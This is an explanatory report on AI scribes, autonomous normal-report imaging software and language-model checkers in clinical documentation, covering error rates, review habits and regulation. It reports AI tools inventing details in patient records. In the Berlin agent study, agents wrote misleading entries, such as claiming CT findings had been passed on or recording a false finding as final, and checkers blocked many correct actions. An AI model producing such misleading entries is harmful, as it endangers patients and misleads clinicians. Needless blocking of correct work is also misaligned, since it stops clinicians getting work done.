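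It is less clear whether AI scribes are worse than clinicians. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, but they cite a scribe vendor's comparison that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. They also cite a study in which 30 blinded raters compared notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard cases and scored the people's notes higher on every measure. According to *For the record*, direct comparisons suggest that AI omits less than clinicians do but adds more irrelevant or invented detail. If so, a clinician who reads the draft closely should catch more of the scribe's extra errors than if it mainly left things out.

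The errors cluster in predictable parts of the note, which could make review quicker. Fox and colleagues suggest checking the allergies and medicines, the patient's identity if the record doesn't supply it, the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud, and any examination or plan recorded as already carried out. One product repeatedly omitted the diagnosis in both of its note formats, so a clinic using it would need to check the diagnosis in every note. Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians who follow this list catch more errors.

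### The randomized trial of two scribes

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to write notes with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with Nabla, or in their usual way. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Physicians given a scribe chose when to use it, and used it in about a third of visits.

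| Change compared with usual care | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing each note | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| Work and burnout survey, 10 to 50 (higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |
| Mental workload, 0 to 400 | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 | −0.23 |

The time savings were small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says that physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while physicians without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster. The net saving was 23 seconds per note, or just under 8 minutes for a day with 20 patients. Physicians with Nabla used it in 29.5% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds for each.

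Larger studies without random assignment have found similar savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports 16 minutes (about 10%) less documentation time a day at five US hospitals. Several studies reviewed in *For the record* found that notes became longer, which gave clinicians more text to check, while the time they spent on notes fell.

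The physicians' wellbeing improved with both scribes, including the one that saved no measurable time, perhaps because not having to remember and type everything is a relief in itself. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, and Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm the result. The improvement is still more convincing than the bigger ones from studies with no comparison group, such as *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, in which the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days.

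The trial relied on physicians' reports to assess safety. When asked how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, physicians gave average scores of 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Both scores are close to "occasionally," which can't be converted into an error rate. UCLA Health says the most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns.

Physicians reported one adverse event, which was mild, in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. This offers some reassurance that scribes rarely cause immediate and obvious harm when physicians review the drafts. But two months is too short for many omissions to have consequences, and a physician who later orders the wrong treatment because the note left something out may never trace the error to the scribe.

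The trial also gives a rough idea of how long physicians spend on review. UCLA physicians using Nabla spent less time on an average note than the 4.5 minutes clinicians took, on average, to edit each draft in simulations cited in *For the record*. The simulated drafts may have needed more work, or the clinicians may have been slower because they were new to the software. But if thorough editing takes 4.5 minutes, a physician who does it saves no time.

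### Referral and clinic letters

The evidence on letters is limited. AI scribes in England already produce summaries for patient letters, referrals and discharge letters, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. But most of the research uses invented patients, and little of it covers ordinary referrals from family doctors to specialists.

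A small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital comes closest to testing whether letters need editing. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 physicians in the eye department wrote a discharge summary and a discharge referral for each of six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Eye specialists then rated the finished documents and the unedited drafts without knowing which was which.

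In the Kyoto trial, the unedited drafts had the lowest quality overall, and the edited drafts scored higher than the physicians' own documents on most measures. In Seoul, by contrast, raters scored unedited emergency notes about as highly as edited ones. The Kyoto tool filled in a fixed template using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for speed, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. The trial is also weak evidence because a single specialist rated each case and the hospital department had helped develop the tool.

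Editing an AI-drafted referral letter took about 53 seconds longer than writing one, which typically took just under three minutes. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 7 seconds faster to 113 seconds slower), but it fits the finding that drafts save little time on short documents. The physicians had also just finished the same patient's discharge summary, so those writing from scratch already knew what to say.

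Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, searched for studies of AI-written outpatient letters, excluding referral letters, and found only seven. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The letters got right or preserved between 10% and 100% of the information, depending on the study and the task.

Only one of the seven, by Farooq and colleagues, started from recorded speech. Two pairs of people acted out four skin consultations, and the researchers compared letters by Heidi, a commercial scribe, ChatGPT-4o and human writers:

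| | Heidi | ChatGPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information included | 85% | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| Satisfaction of two dermatologists (out of 5) | 4.34 | 4.59 | 3.52 |
| Letters needing an adult reading level | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The AI letters were more complete, and the dermatologists preferred them, but the study did not report fabrications. ChatGPT-4o also misspelled brand names of drugs. In another of the seven studies, on orthopedic letters, ChatGPT added details nobody had requested, such as a date for removing a cast, and some of these were wrong. A wrong date could lead a patient to come in for cast removal on the wrong day.

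*Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters* tested AI-written letters for five standard scenarios. The letters scored 4.58 out of 5 for language and 2.70 out of 3 for structure, but 94% fell outside the target length of 300 to 400 words. Some did not clearly separate normal from abnormal examination findings, which is a serious fault because a referral letter may determine how long the patient waits.

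A draft that seems to need little editing can still be dangerous. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had seven German oncologists assess 50 AI-written explanations of treatment recommendations for cancer patients. The oncologists typically judged the editing effort to be low. Yet 5 of 25 documents contained a critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, as did 10 of 25 when the model also received an expert's example to imitate. This increase could be due to chance. The example made the text more like the expert's on automatic measures, so a hospital relying on those measures could have chosen the version with more critical errors.

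### Wrong statements that reached patients' records

In March 2026, an Australian patient, Rebecca Green, had surgery for kidney stones. She later read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor saying she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that Green had agreed to let an AI scribe document her first appointment.

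The urologist was responsible for checking the letter before it went out. She apologized and corrected it, but could not find out how the statement got there, though she said it seemed to come from an error in dictation or transcription. The family doctor might have questioned it next, but had not been at the appointment and had little reason to doubt a specialist's letter. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and worried that a record of illegal drug use could affect her claim.

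The letter recorded a false fact and used it to explain the patient's bleeding. The explanation makes the error harder to spot, because it gives the reader reason to think the urologist had considered that fact. It could also have led another doctor to stop looking for the real cause.

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected similar cases from the NHS, where 27 different scribes are in use. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four:

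- A patient's test result read "null demyelination," but the scribe dropped "null," so the patient heard that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

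The doctor who held the consultation should have checked the draft in each case, but some errors would have been easier to catch than others. A doctor reading the Prozac note would only have had to remember that the drug never came up, and anyone with the test result open could have seen that "null" was missing. The similar drug name and the missing migraine instruction would have been easier to overlook.

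Healthwatch found that patients often notice the errors themselves, and warned that an error may stay in the record if they don't. Patients are good at spotting false claims about their own habits, but few would know that a dose is wrong or that a test result is missing a word, and many never see the letter. The reported cases therefore probably overrepresent errors that are obvious to patients, and they can't show how often errors get through. They do show that the required review sometimes fails, or doesn't happen, in ordinary practice.

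### How much users check

None of the incident reports records whether the doctor read the draft. The survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues gives more information about users' habits, though most of them used ChatGPT rather than scribes. Of the 56 regular users, 78.6% used AI for referral and discharge letters. At the average checking rate of 70%, someone who drafts 20 letters a week with AI would put six into the record without checking them line by line.

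These regular AI users were almost as likely to worry about factual errors (73.2%) as colleagues who did not use AI regularly (77.1%). Regular users were less worried about confidentiality and legal liability, and they trusted the output more. Telling clinicians that AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to change much, because most of them already know.

Stoiacovici and colleagues argue that hospitals should train staff in checking as a separate skill and monitor whether they do it. That seems sensible, but the survey didn't test training, and only 46% of the staff invited returned a questionnaire. Respondents may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues. Stoiacovici and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 1,005 British family doctors, in which one in four used generative AI and 95% of those users had received no professional training in it.

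### Errors that pass into later summaries

Once a clinician signs a note, any errors in it become source material for later documents. If an AI tool then summarizes the chart and repeats a false statement from the note, a reviewer who checks the summary against the chart will find that the note supports the statement.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often this happens. They took the records of 300 hospital stays from before language models and had a model rewrite a passage in one note from each record. They then made a second version of the passage that also mentioned a diagnosis the record did not support, worded as an open possibility. Another model wrote a hospital course from each version of the record. The researchers counted the cases where the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the record that mentioned it.

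The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's condition, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. Rates for the five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Nearly all the summaries kept the wording tentative, and at most 0.6% stated the diagnosis as confirmed. The standard automatic scores for summary quality did not reflect the difference, so a hospital that monitored its tool with those scores would have seen no change.

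A single summary usually omits the false diagnosis, but the altered note stays in the chart, and each new summary may include it. If each summary had an independent 24.6% chance of including the diagnosis, it would appear in at least one of four summaries 68% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that omits a sentence once is likely to omit it again.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 passed into the summary, and the clinician judged five of the seven likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The numbers are very small, and the errors were artificial.

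Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when AI-written summaries accumulate in a chart, with no errors deliberately added. When these summaries made up half of the record, the next summary's accuracy score was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when passages copied from human notes took up the same space. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between one attempt and the next. Having a model reword the human passages without changing their content made no difference, so the AI's phrasing was not the cause. A hospital could limit the effect by labelling AI-written summaries and leaving them out when a model drafts the next document, so that each draft starts from the original notes. But a signed consultation note is one of those originals, so errors in it, such as an invented drug habit or a splint that nobody applied, would remain.

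## Reports released without a clinician's sign-off, and what the rules require

Almost every clinical document still needs a clinician's signature, but two products in Europe are certified to issue reports that no clinician has read. Both analyze medical images and can report only that an image is normal.

The Lithuanian company Oxipit received the first certificate in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* says ChestLink does this "without any involvement from a radiologist." In Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a consultant who has seen the company's declaration of conformity confirms that it is correct, but prefers to call the product partly autonomous because it handles only normal X-rays.

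The other product is breast screening software from Vara, a Berlin company. On September 2, 2026, Vara (2026) announced that the software had been certified in the same European risk class, Class IIb. It can report clearly normal screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads each remaining examination. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that women with symptoms are outside the scope and that Vara has not named the body that assessed the software.

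A certificate lets a company sell the product for this use, but national rules determine whether a hospital may use it that way. UK radiation regulations require a human to be the final signatory of each report, so reporting without one is currently illegal there, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, does not expect screening programs to adopt the new mode right away.

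### How the software chooses which images to report

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes how an earlier version of Vara's software sorted mammograms. Vara funded the study.

1. A neural network gives each examination a score from 0 (not suspicious) to 1 (very suspicious).
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the software classes the examination as normal.
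3. If the score is above that threshold, a radiologist reads the examination without seeing the software's opinion.
4. If the score is also above a second, much higher threshold and the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the software shows a warning and asks for another look.

In the newly certified mode, the examinations in step 2 get a normal report immediately. The lower threshold therefore determines both how much work the software saves and how many cancers it misses. Developers set it by choosing what share of the cancers in old examinations with known outcomes must score above it. Leibig and colleagues tested several settings at two screening sites that the software had not learned from. The last column below is a calculation that assumes 62 cancers per 10,000 women, the rate in a later study of Vara's software.

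| Share of cancers meant to reach a radiologist | Examinations correctly classed as normal | Cancers classed as normal, per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 0.6 |
| 98% | 53.1% | 1.2 |
| 97% | 63.0% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 73.8% | 3.1 |

For every 10,000 women, the loosest setting would spare radiologists about 2,900 more examinations than the strictest, but it would miss two or three more cancers.

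When the software assessed every case without a radiologist, it found 84.6% of the cancers at the two new sites, compared with an average of 87.2% for a single radiologist, and it produced more false alarms. It can be good enough to report some examinations on its own only because the uncertain ones go to a radiologist.

ChestLink is also limited to adults X-rayed standing up, with the beam passing from back to front, according to *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022). This excludes many of the sickest patients, who are X-rayed in bed.

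Vara has a second fallback for problems that affect a whole site. A monitoring system called ATMON tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women for more tests. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading everything.

### Missed findings per 10,000 examinations

The best evidence on Vara comes from Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Bunk is Vara's co-founder. The study covered 461,818 women in Germany, and radiologists read every mammogram, so it did not test the mode that Vara now has permission to sell. But the software tagged 262,055 examinations (56.7%) as normal, and the radiologists found cancer in 45 of these women. If nobody had read those examinations, the program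 would have missed these cancers:

45 ÷ 461,818 × 10,000 = 1.0 per 10,000 women screened

The other rows of this table show the same calculation for three studies of ChestLink. The British figures come from a conference presentation summarized in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, and the Danish figures come from *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues.

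| Study | Classed as normal, per 10,000 | Missed, per 10,000 | Share of normal reports that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vara, German screening | 5,674 | 1.0 cancers | 1 in 5,800 |
| ChestLink, British hospitals and clinics | 1,187 | 1.8 clinically significant findings | 1 in 655 |
| ChestLink, Finnish primary care | 1,776 | 9.4 potentially significant findings, none critical | 1 in 189 |
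| ChestLink, Danish hospitals | 850 | 65 abnormalities, of which 6.5 critical | 1 in 13 |

The published sensitivities look similar. ChestLink referred 99.8% of abnormal X-rays to a person in Finland and 99.1% in Denmark, and Vara's software referred 98.4% of the cancers that the German program found. Yet the chance that a given normal report is wrong differs more than 400-fold between the first and last rows, largely because fewer than 1% of the German women had cancer, while 72% of the Danish patients had an abnormal X-ray. Releasing reports unread is therefore much riskier on a hospital ward than in a screening program, even if the ward's software has a higher sensitivity.

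The studies also differ on what counts as a miss. In Finland, ChestLink classified 156 X-rays as normal that the original radiologist had not. Two radiologists on the research team reviewed these and decided that 147 of the findings were insignificant, such as healed rib fractures, which left nine misses. Without that review, the miss rate would be 163 per 10,000 instead of 9.4. Most of those decisions sound reasonable for primary care, but the team worked with Oxipit. The team also dismissed findings visible only from the side because the software could not yet read side views.

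In Denmark, the radiologists' own reports picked up only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. This doesn't show that ChestLink reads X-rays better than they do, because the software only had to decide whether an X-ray was clearly normal, and it held back 309 of the 429 that were. Software that held back every X-ray would score 100% but save no work. The comparison does suggest that radiologists would have missed some of the same abnormalities, so releasing reports unread probably adds fewer misses than the table shows.

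For Vara, the 45 cancers are a better estimate of the extra misses because radiologists actually found them. The figure may be slightly low. Radiologists using Vara's viewer could see the "normal" tag and may have searched less hard. They found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 tagged examinations, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where neither radiologist had reported with that viewer. Chance could just about explain the difference. At the control group's rate, the program would miss 1.3 cancers per 10,000 women instead of 1.0.

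Finding those 45 cancers took an estimated 5,700 hours of reading, or roughly 126 hours per cancer. That counts two readers for each of the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, at 39 seconds per reading, the average for radiologists using the viewer. The average may include interruptions, since the median was only 16 seconds. The program also recalled 3,067 of these women for more tests, and all but 45 turned out not to have cancer.

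Eisemann and colleagues estimated the results if nobody had read the tagged examinations in the AI group. The program would still have found 16.7% more cancers than standard screening, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything, and it would have recalled 15% fewer women than standard screening. The extra cancers come largely from the warnings in step 4, and a program could keep those warnings while radiologists still read every mammogram, so the case for releasing reports unread rests on saving time and avoiding unnecessary recalls. A program has to weigh those benefits against missing about one more cancer per 10,000 women. That could well be a good trade for a program that can't find enough radiologists.

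### Why this is different from releasing a draft

A normal report from Vara or ChestLink makes one claim, that nothing in the image needs attention. Researchers can check that claim against what radiologists found, count the mistakes and adjust the threshold if there are too many. A discharge summary makes dozens of claims about diagnoses, doses and appointments. Any of them can be wrong, and the summary can also omit something, which isn't possible with a single yes-or-no answer.

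Drafting software also usually writes something for every patient. Northwestern's model produced a draft even when the X-ray was hard to interpret, as in most of the urgent pneumothorax cases that its alerts missed. ChestLink could pass such an X-ray to a radiologist without reporting on it. To release drafts selectively in the same way, a hospital would need a score that reliably separates correct drafts from faulty ones, and a clinician to write the remaining reports.

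Even a correct normal report can be inadequate. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is clear. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend the scan, but a standard normal report may reassure the patient's doctor. Screening mostly avoids this problem because the women screened have no symptoms to interpret.

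Monitoring is harder once nobody reads the images. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the software calls normal. This would work for fairly common mistakes but not for rare ones. The typical German site in the Vara study screened about 40,000 women. About 22,700 of them would have had an automatic report, and those reports would have missed about four cancers. Rereading 5% of the reports would uncover 0.2 cancers on average. ATMON's daily signals should reveal a broken scanner or a sudden change in scores much sooner, but a slow increase in missed cancers might become visible only when women develop symptoms months or years later.

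### Drafting tools in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given breakthrough device status to at least two products that draft radiology reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported in June that Aidoc's First Read had received it for chest X-rays. In November, Harrison.ai announced the same status for its drafting software.

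The FDA grants breakthrough status when there is a reasonable expectation that a device could improve the diagnosis or treatment of a serious condition. The company then gets closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but it still has to show that the device is safe and effective before selling it. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes the product as investigational and reports that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization.

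Neither company proposes to remove the radiologist. Harrison.ai says a radiologist will review, edit and approve every report, and Aidoc calls First Read's text preliminary. Harrison.ai's figures also measure drafts as an aid to radiologists. In a pilot study, drafts cut reporting time by 49%, and in internal tests they contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Harrison.ai's announcement doesn't give the share of abnormalities that radiologists found and the drafts missed, which would be needed to judge whether a draft could be released unread.

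US regulators have allowed diagnosis by software alone. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and doesn't need a clinician to interpret the result. Like Vara's software, it is limited to one narrow task.

### AI scribes in Britain and Australia

In Britain, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device can depend on whether a clinician reviews its output. The device regulator, the MHRA, published guidance for Great Britain in July 2026. Its *Ambient voice technology enabled products* states that some scribes are medical devices and others are not. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, a product is not a device if its only intended purpose is to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Stanciuc's statement that the MHRA has not classified AI scribes as medical devices is therefore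 too broad, but many ordinary scribes probably do fall outside the device rules.

A manufacturer of such a scribe doesn't have to meet device standards for safety and performance, so the clinician who reviews the draft becomes the main safeguard. According to MedDeviceGuide, a trade site, the MHRA's announcement made clinicians responsible for reviewing the output and set out what the agency expects of hospital boards. Doctors and patient groups object that clinicians aren't trained to judge how accurate these products are.

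The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects for a different reason. The guidance relies heavily on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so two scribes that do the same thing could face different rules if their makers describe them differently. The college also argues that a summary can influence diagnosis and treatment even if the scribe's maker calls it documentation. The urologist's letter about psychedelic mushrooms, for example, offered an explanation for the patient's bleeding.

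Many of the errors in AI scribe notes come from how the software selects what to leave out of a consultation. Typists don't make that selection, which is a reason to regulate scribes more strictly. There is still a reasonable argument against full device rules, which could keep small companies out of the market and delay improvements. Typists and dictation software also make mistakes, and nobody regulates a typist as a medical device.

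Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that Australia's regulator examined what 12 AI scribes do and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered their product as one, and they relied on standard disclaimers instead.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health to include a disclaimer saying so and explain how to reach a human. A clinic can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

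The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a professional read the drafts, but the law doesn't specify how carefully they must read or require them to change anything. In Biro's simulation, 15 of 20 physicians failed to correct a reply that mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. If those physicians had been in California and had read the drafts before sending them, all 15 messages could have gone out without a disclaimer. The parents would have had less reason to question the advice than if the clinic had sent the unread draft with a warning.

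California could require a line saying that AI drafted the message and a named clinician reviewed it. The line would be accurate on both points, but patients might soon stop noticing it if it appeared on every message.

### What a signature is worth

A clinician who signs a document takes responsibility for its contents, and blaming the software would usually be a poor defense if a careful colleague would have noticed the error. The signature carries the same legal weight however long the clinician spent on the draft, so it is a more reliable guide to who is responsible than to whether anyone checked the text.

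The British guidance and the Californian exemption both treat review as a safeguard, but neither addresses how well it works. Review catches some types of error better than others. In the children's emergency trial, physicians removed most of the unsupported additions but left in most of the wrong abbreviations. A regulator that accepted a signature as proof of accuracy would wrongly treat many of the documents that contained errors as accurate.

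There are still good reasons to require a clinician's sign-off. When Rebecca Green found the false statement about mushrooms in her record, she could go to the urologist who had signed the letter, and the urologist corrected it. With an unsigned report, it is less clear whom to ask. Nash and colleagues say there is no established framework for who answers for an AI's errors. Instructions for existing products typically make the clinician responsible for any decision, which makes little sense if no clinician was involved. Some people think the manufacturer should be liable, and others think the hospital that chose the software should be. The courts will probably have to settle some of this.

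Clinicians also know things that software cannot get from the record. A doctor who treated the patient will usually know, for example, that nobody applied the splint mentioned in a draft. This knowledge is the strongest argument for keeping the clinician's sign-off on notes, letters and discharge summaries. It matters much less for a screening mammogram, because the radiologist has usually never met the woman and works mainly from the same images as the software.

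If the clinician who signs a report takes the blame for any error, however, the manufacturer has less reason to prevent errors and the hospital has less reason to allow time for checking. European law is moving toward supervision of the whole system for high-risk AI. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in medical devices from August 2028, and Vara presents ATMON as a way to provide this without a person reading each examination. Regulators could similarly have hospitals that rely on signatures recheck a sample of signed drafts against the source and report how many errors their clinicians caught. This would be easier than auditing Vara's normal reports, because errors are far more common in drafts, so a few hundred documents would be enough to reveal a poor detection rate.

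## Using software to check reports before they are signed

An audit of signed documents finds errors that are already in patients' records. A hospital could catch some of them sooner by running a second program over each draft and showing the clinician a list of possible errors before sign-off. Fatigue doesn't affect the program, and it doesn't skip lines. It would justify less human editing only if it finds errors that clinicians miss and clinicians keep looking for the errors it can't find.

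### Proofreading emergency radiology reports

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested language models as proofreaders at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. They took 200 emergency reports that experts had confirmed were error-free and planted 127 errors in half of them, at most two per report. The errors included swaps of left and right, confusion of millimeters with centimeters, misspellings, wrongly inserted words and omissions. In most omissions, the impression left out something described in the findings section.

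DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did best of the five models tested but found only 51% of the errors. The researchers then added six example reports to the model's instructions and compared it with radiologists on 100 of the reports, which contained 64 errors. Both the model and the radiologists were given only the text of the reports.

| Reader | Errors found | Omissions found (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
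| DeepSeek-R1 without examples | 60.9% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with examples | 84.4% | 12 |
| Two senior radiologists | 93.8% and 84.4% | 11 and 8 |
| Two attending radiologists | 70.3% and 68.8% | 8 and 7 |
| Two residents | 53.1% and 51.6% | 6 and 5 |

With examples, the model found all 12 omissions, while the residents found 50% and 42%. The abstract gives 25% for the weaker resident, but only 5 of 12 fits that resident's total. The 25% may have been copied from the model's score without examples. The model also found more errors than the attending radiologists, though that difference could be due to chance. The gap was clearer on 100 reports from two other hospitals, where the model found 95% of the 60 errors, an attending found 72%, and a resident found 62%.

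### What the false alarms cost

Half of the reports in the planted-error test contained an error, so most of the model's alerts were correct. It raised only five false alarms while finding 54 errors. Real reports have fewer errors. When the team ran the model on 800 of them, it flagged 207, and two senior radiologists judged that 117 of the flags were true errors. That is a positive predictive value of 56.5%, meaning that 56.5% of the alerts were right. The other 90 were false alarms:

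90 ÷ 117 = 0.77 false alarms per true error

If a radiologist needs 30 seconds to dismiss a false alarm, dismissing all 90 would take 45 minutes, or 23 seconds per true error, whereas proofreading all 800 reports at the speed of the fastest radiologist in the study would take about 24 hours. But radiologists may start to dismiss alerts without reading them when more than four in ten are wrong. Many of the false alarms were about trivial findings left out of the impression, so a radiologist who accepted them all would produce longer reports with the important points harder to find. The reviewers considered 17 of the 90 potentially useful, however.

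The 117 errors include only those the model flagged, although Shen and colleagues treat that number as the total. The number of errors the model missed in real reports is unknown.

The rate of false alarms varies greatly between studies. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3, another Chinese model, on 95,582 real reports, 4.6% of which contained an error. It caught 99% of the reports with errors, and about 90% of the reports it flagged had an error, or roughly one false alarm for every nine correct flags. Senior radiologists had routinely reviewed these reports, so many of the errors had apparently already got past a human check. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found only 12 to 14 true errors per 1,000 reports. Their first system sent 192 of every 1,000 reports to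 a human, or about 14 false alarms per true error. Checking the reports in three passes cut the 192 to 88, or about six false alarms per true error, without finding fewer errors.

A checker that works well today could become a nuisance as drafts improve. If it raises the same number of false alarms while the drafts contain fewer errors, a larger share of its alerts will be wrong.

All of these studies tested reports written by radiologists, which contain typing errors and contradictions that a proofreader can spot. A language model rarely misspells a word, and if it misses a nodule, it will probably describe the lungs as normal in both the findings and the impression, so a proofreader would see no contradiction.

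### What fixed rules catch and what needs a model

A checker can also be a set of fixed rules, which cost little to run and give the same answer every time. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with a model checker at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The study tested both on AI agents, language models that open records and write entries themselves. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared the radiology part of a cancer case conference, or updated the status of a follow-up scan. All 48 cases were invented, and 43 also had a version with a misleading statement in a document from outside the department, such as a letter naming the wrong side.

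Six agents made 1,638 attempts. Without the fixed rules or the model checker, 19.4% of attempts contained an error that could have had immediate consequences for the patient. With 11 fixed rules, this fell to 16.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding the model checker reduced it to 13.2%. Together, the two safeguards prevented about a third of these errors, close to the share that physicians caught in Biro's simulation.

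| Error in the entry | Fixed rules | Model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source that doesn't exist, is out of date or concerns another examination | Designed to catch it | Rarely needed |
| Claims a phone call or final report that nobody documented | Designed to catch it | Rarely needed |
| Turns "possible" into "definite," or loses a "no" | Not checked | Designed to catch it |
| Calls an old finding new | Not checked | Designed to catch it |
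| Swaps left and right | No specific rule | Can catch it if a source contradicts it |
| Leaves out an important finding | Not checked | Checked at the end of the task |
| Repeats a plausible outside statement that is wrong | Not checked | Often missed |

In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The day before, someone had phoned in the result of a chest X-ray. An agent added that call to the CT summary, which made it look as though the CT findings had been passed on. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the statement and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot.

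In another case, both safeguards failed. An agent recorded that a patient definitely had no clot, based on an outside scan from two days earlier, and marked the report as final. The rules flagged only the word "final," because the hospital's own report was still a draft. The agent deleted that claim but left the false statement that the patient had no clot in the record.

The Berlin rules did not directly check for swaps of left and right, although that sounds easy to automate. Language models catch such swaps fairly often when two parts of a report disagree. DeepSeek-R1 found 16 of 18 when given examples, but the results are worse for other models. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested reports in which findings had been moved to the wrong place in the body. GPT-4.1 caught these errors in 82% of CT reports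 but only 49% of MRI reports. It caught even fewer physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain (34% to 48%). GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the researchers gave it no examples. But every report in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often it would have raised a false alarm.

The safeguards in Berlin also blocked a lot of correct work. Together, the two safeguards blocked 595 actions, of which 404 were correct, or about two unnecessary blocks for each justified one. This did little harm in the simulation because the agents tried again, but a clinician interrupted that often would probably try to switch the checker off.

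### Finding what a draft left out

DeepSeek-R1 had a perfect score on omissions, while Fox and colleagues found that model checkers are very poor at spotting omissions in AI scribe notes, but the two tasks were different. In the radiology test, the missing finding was still on the page, a few lines above the impression. To find an omission in a scribe's note, the checker has to work out from the transcript what the note should have said.

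Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a correct note and a copy with one error. They used eight versions of a checker to score each note against the transcript. The checkers scored the copy below the correct note 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Ties count as half, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions didn't help much, and a model from another company had the same weakness.

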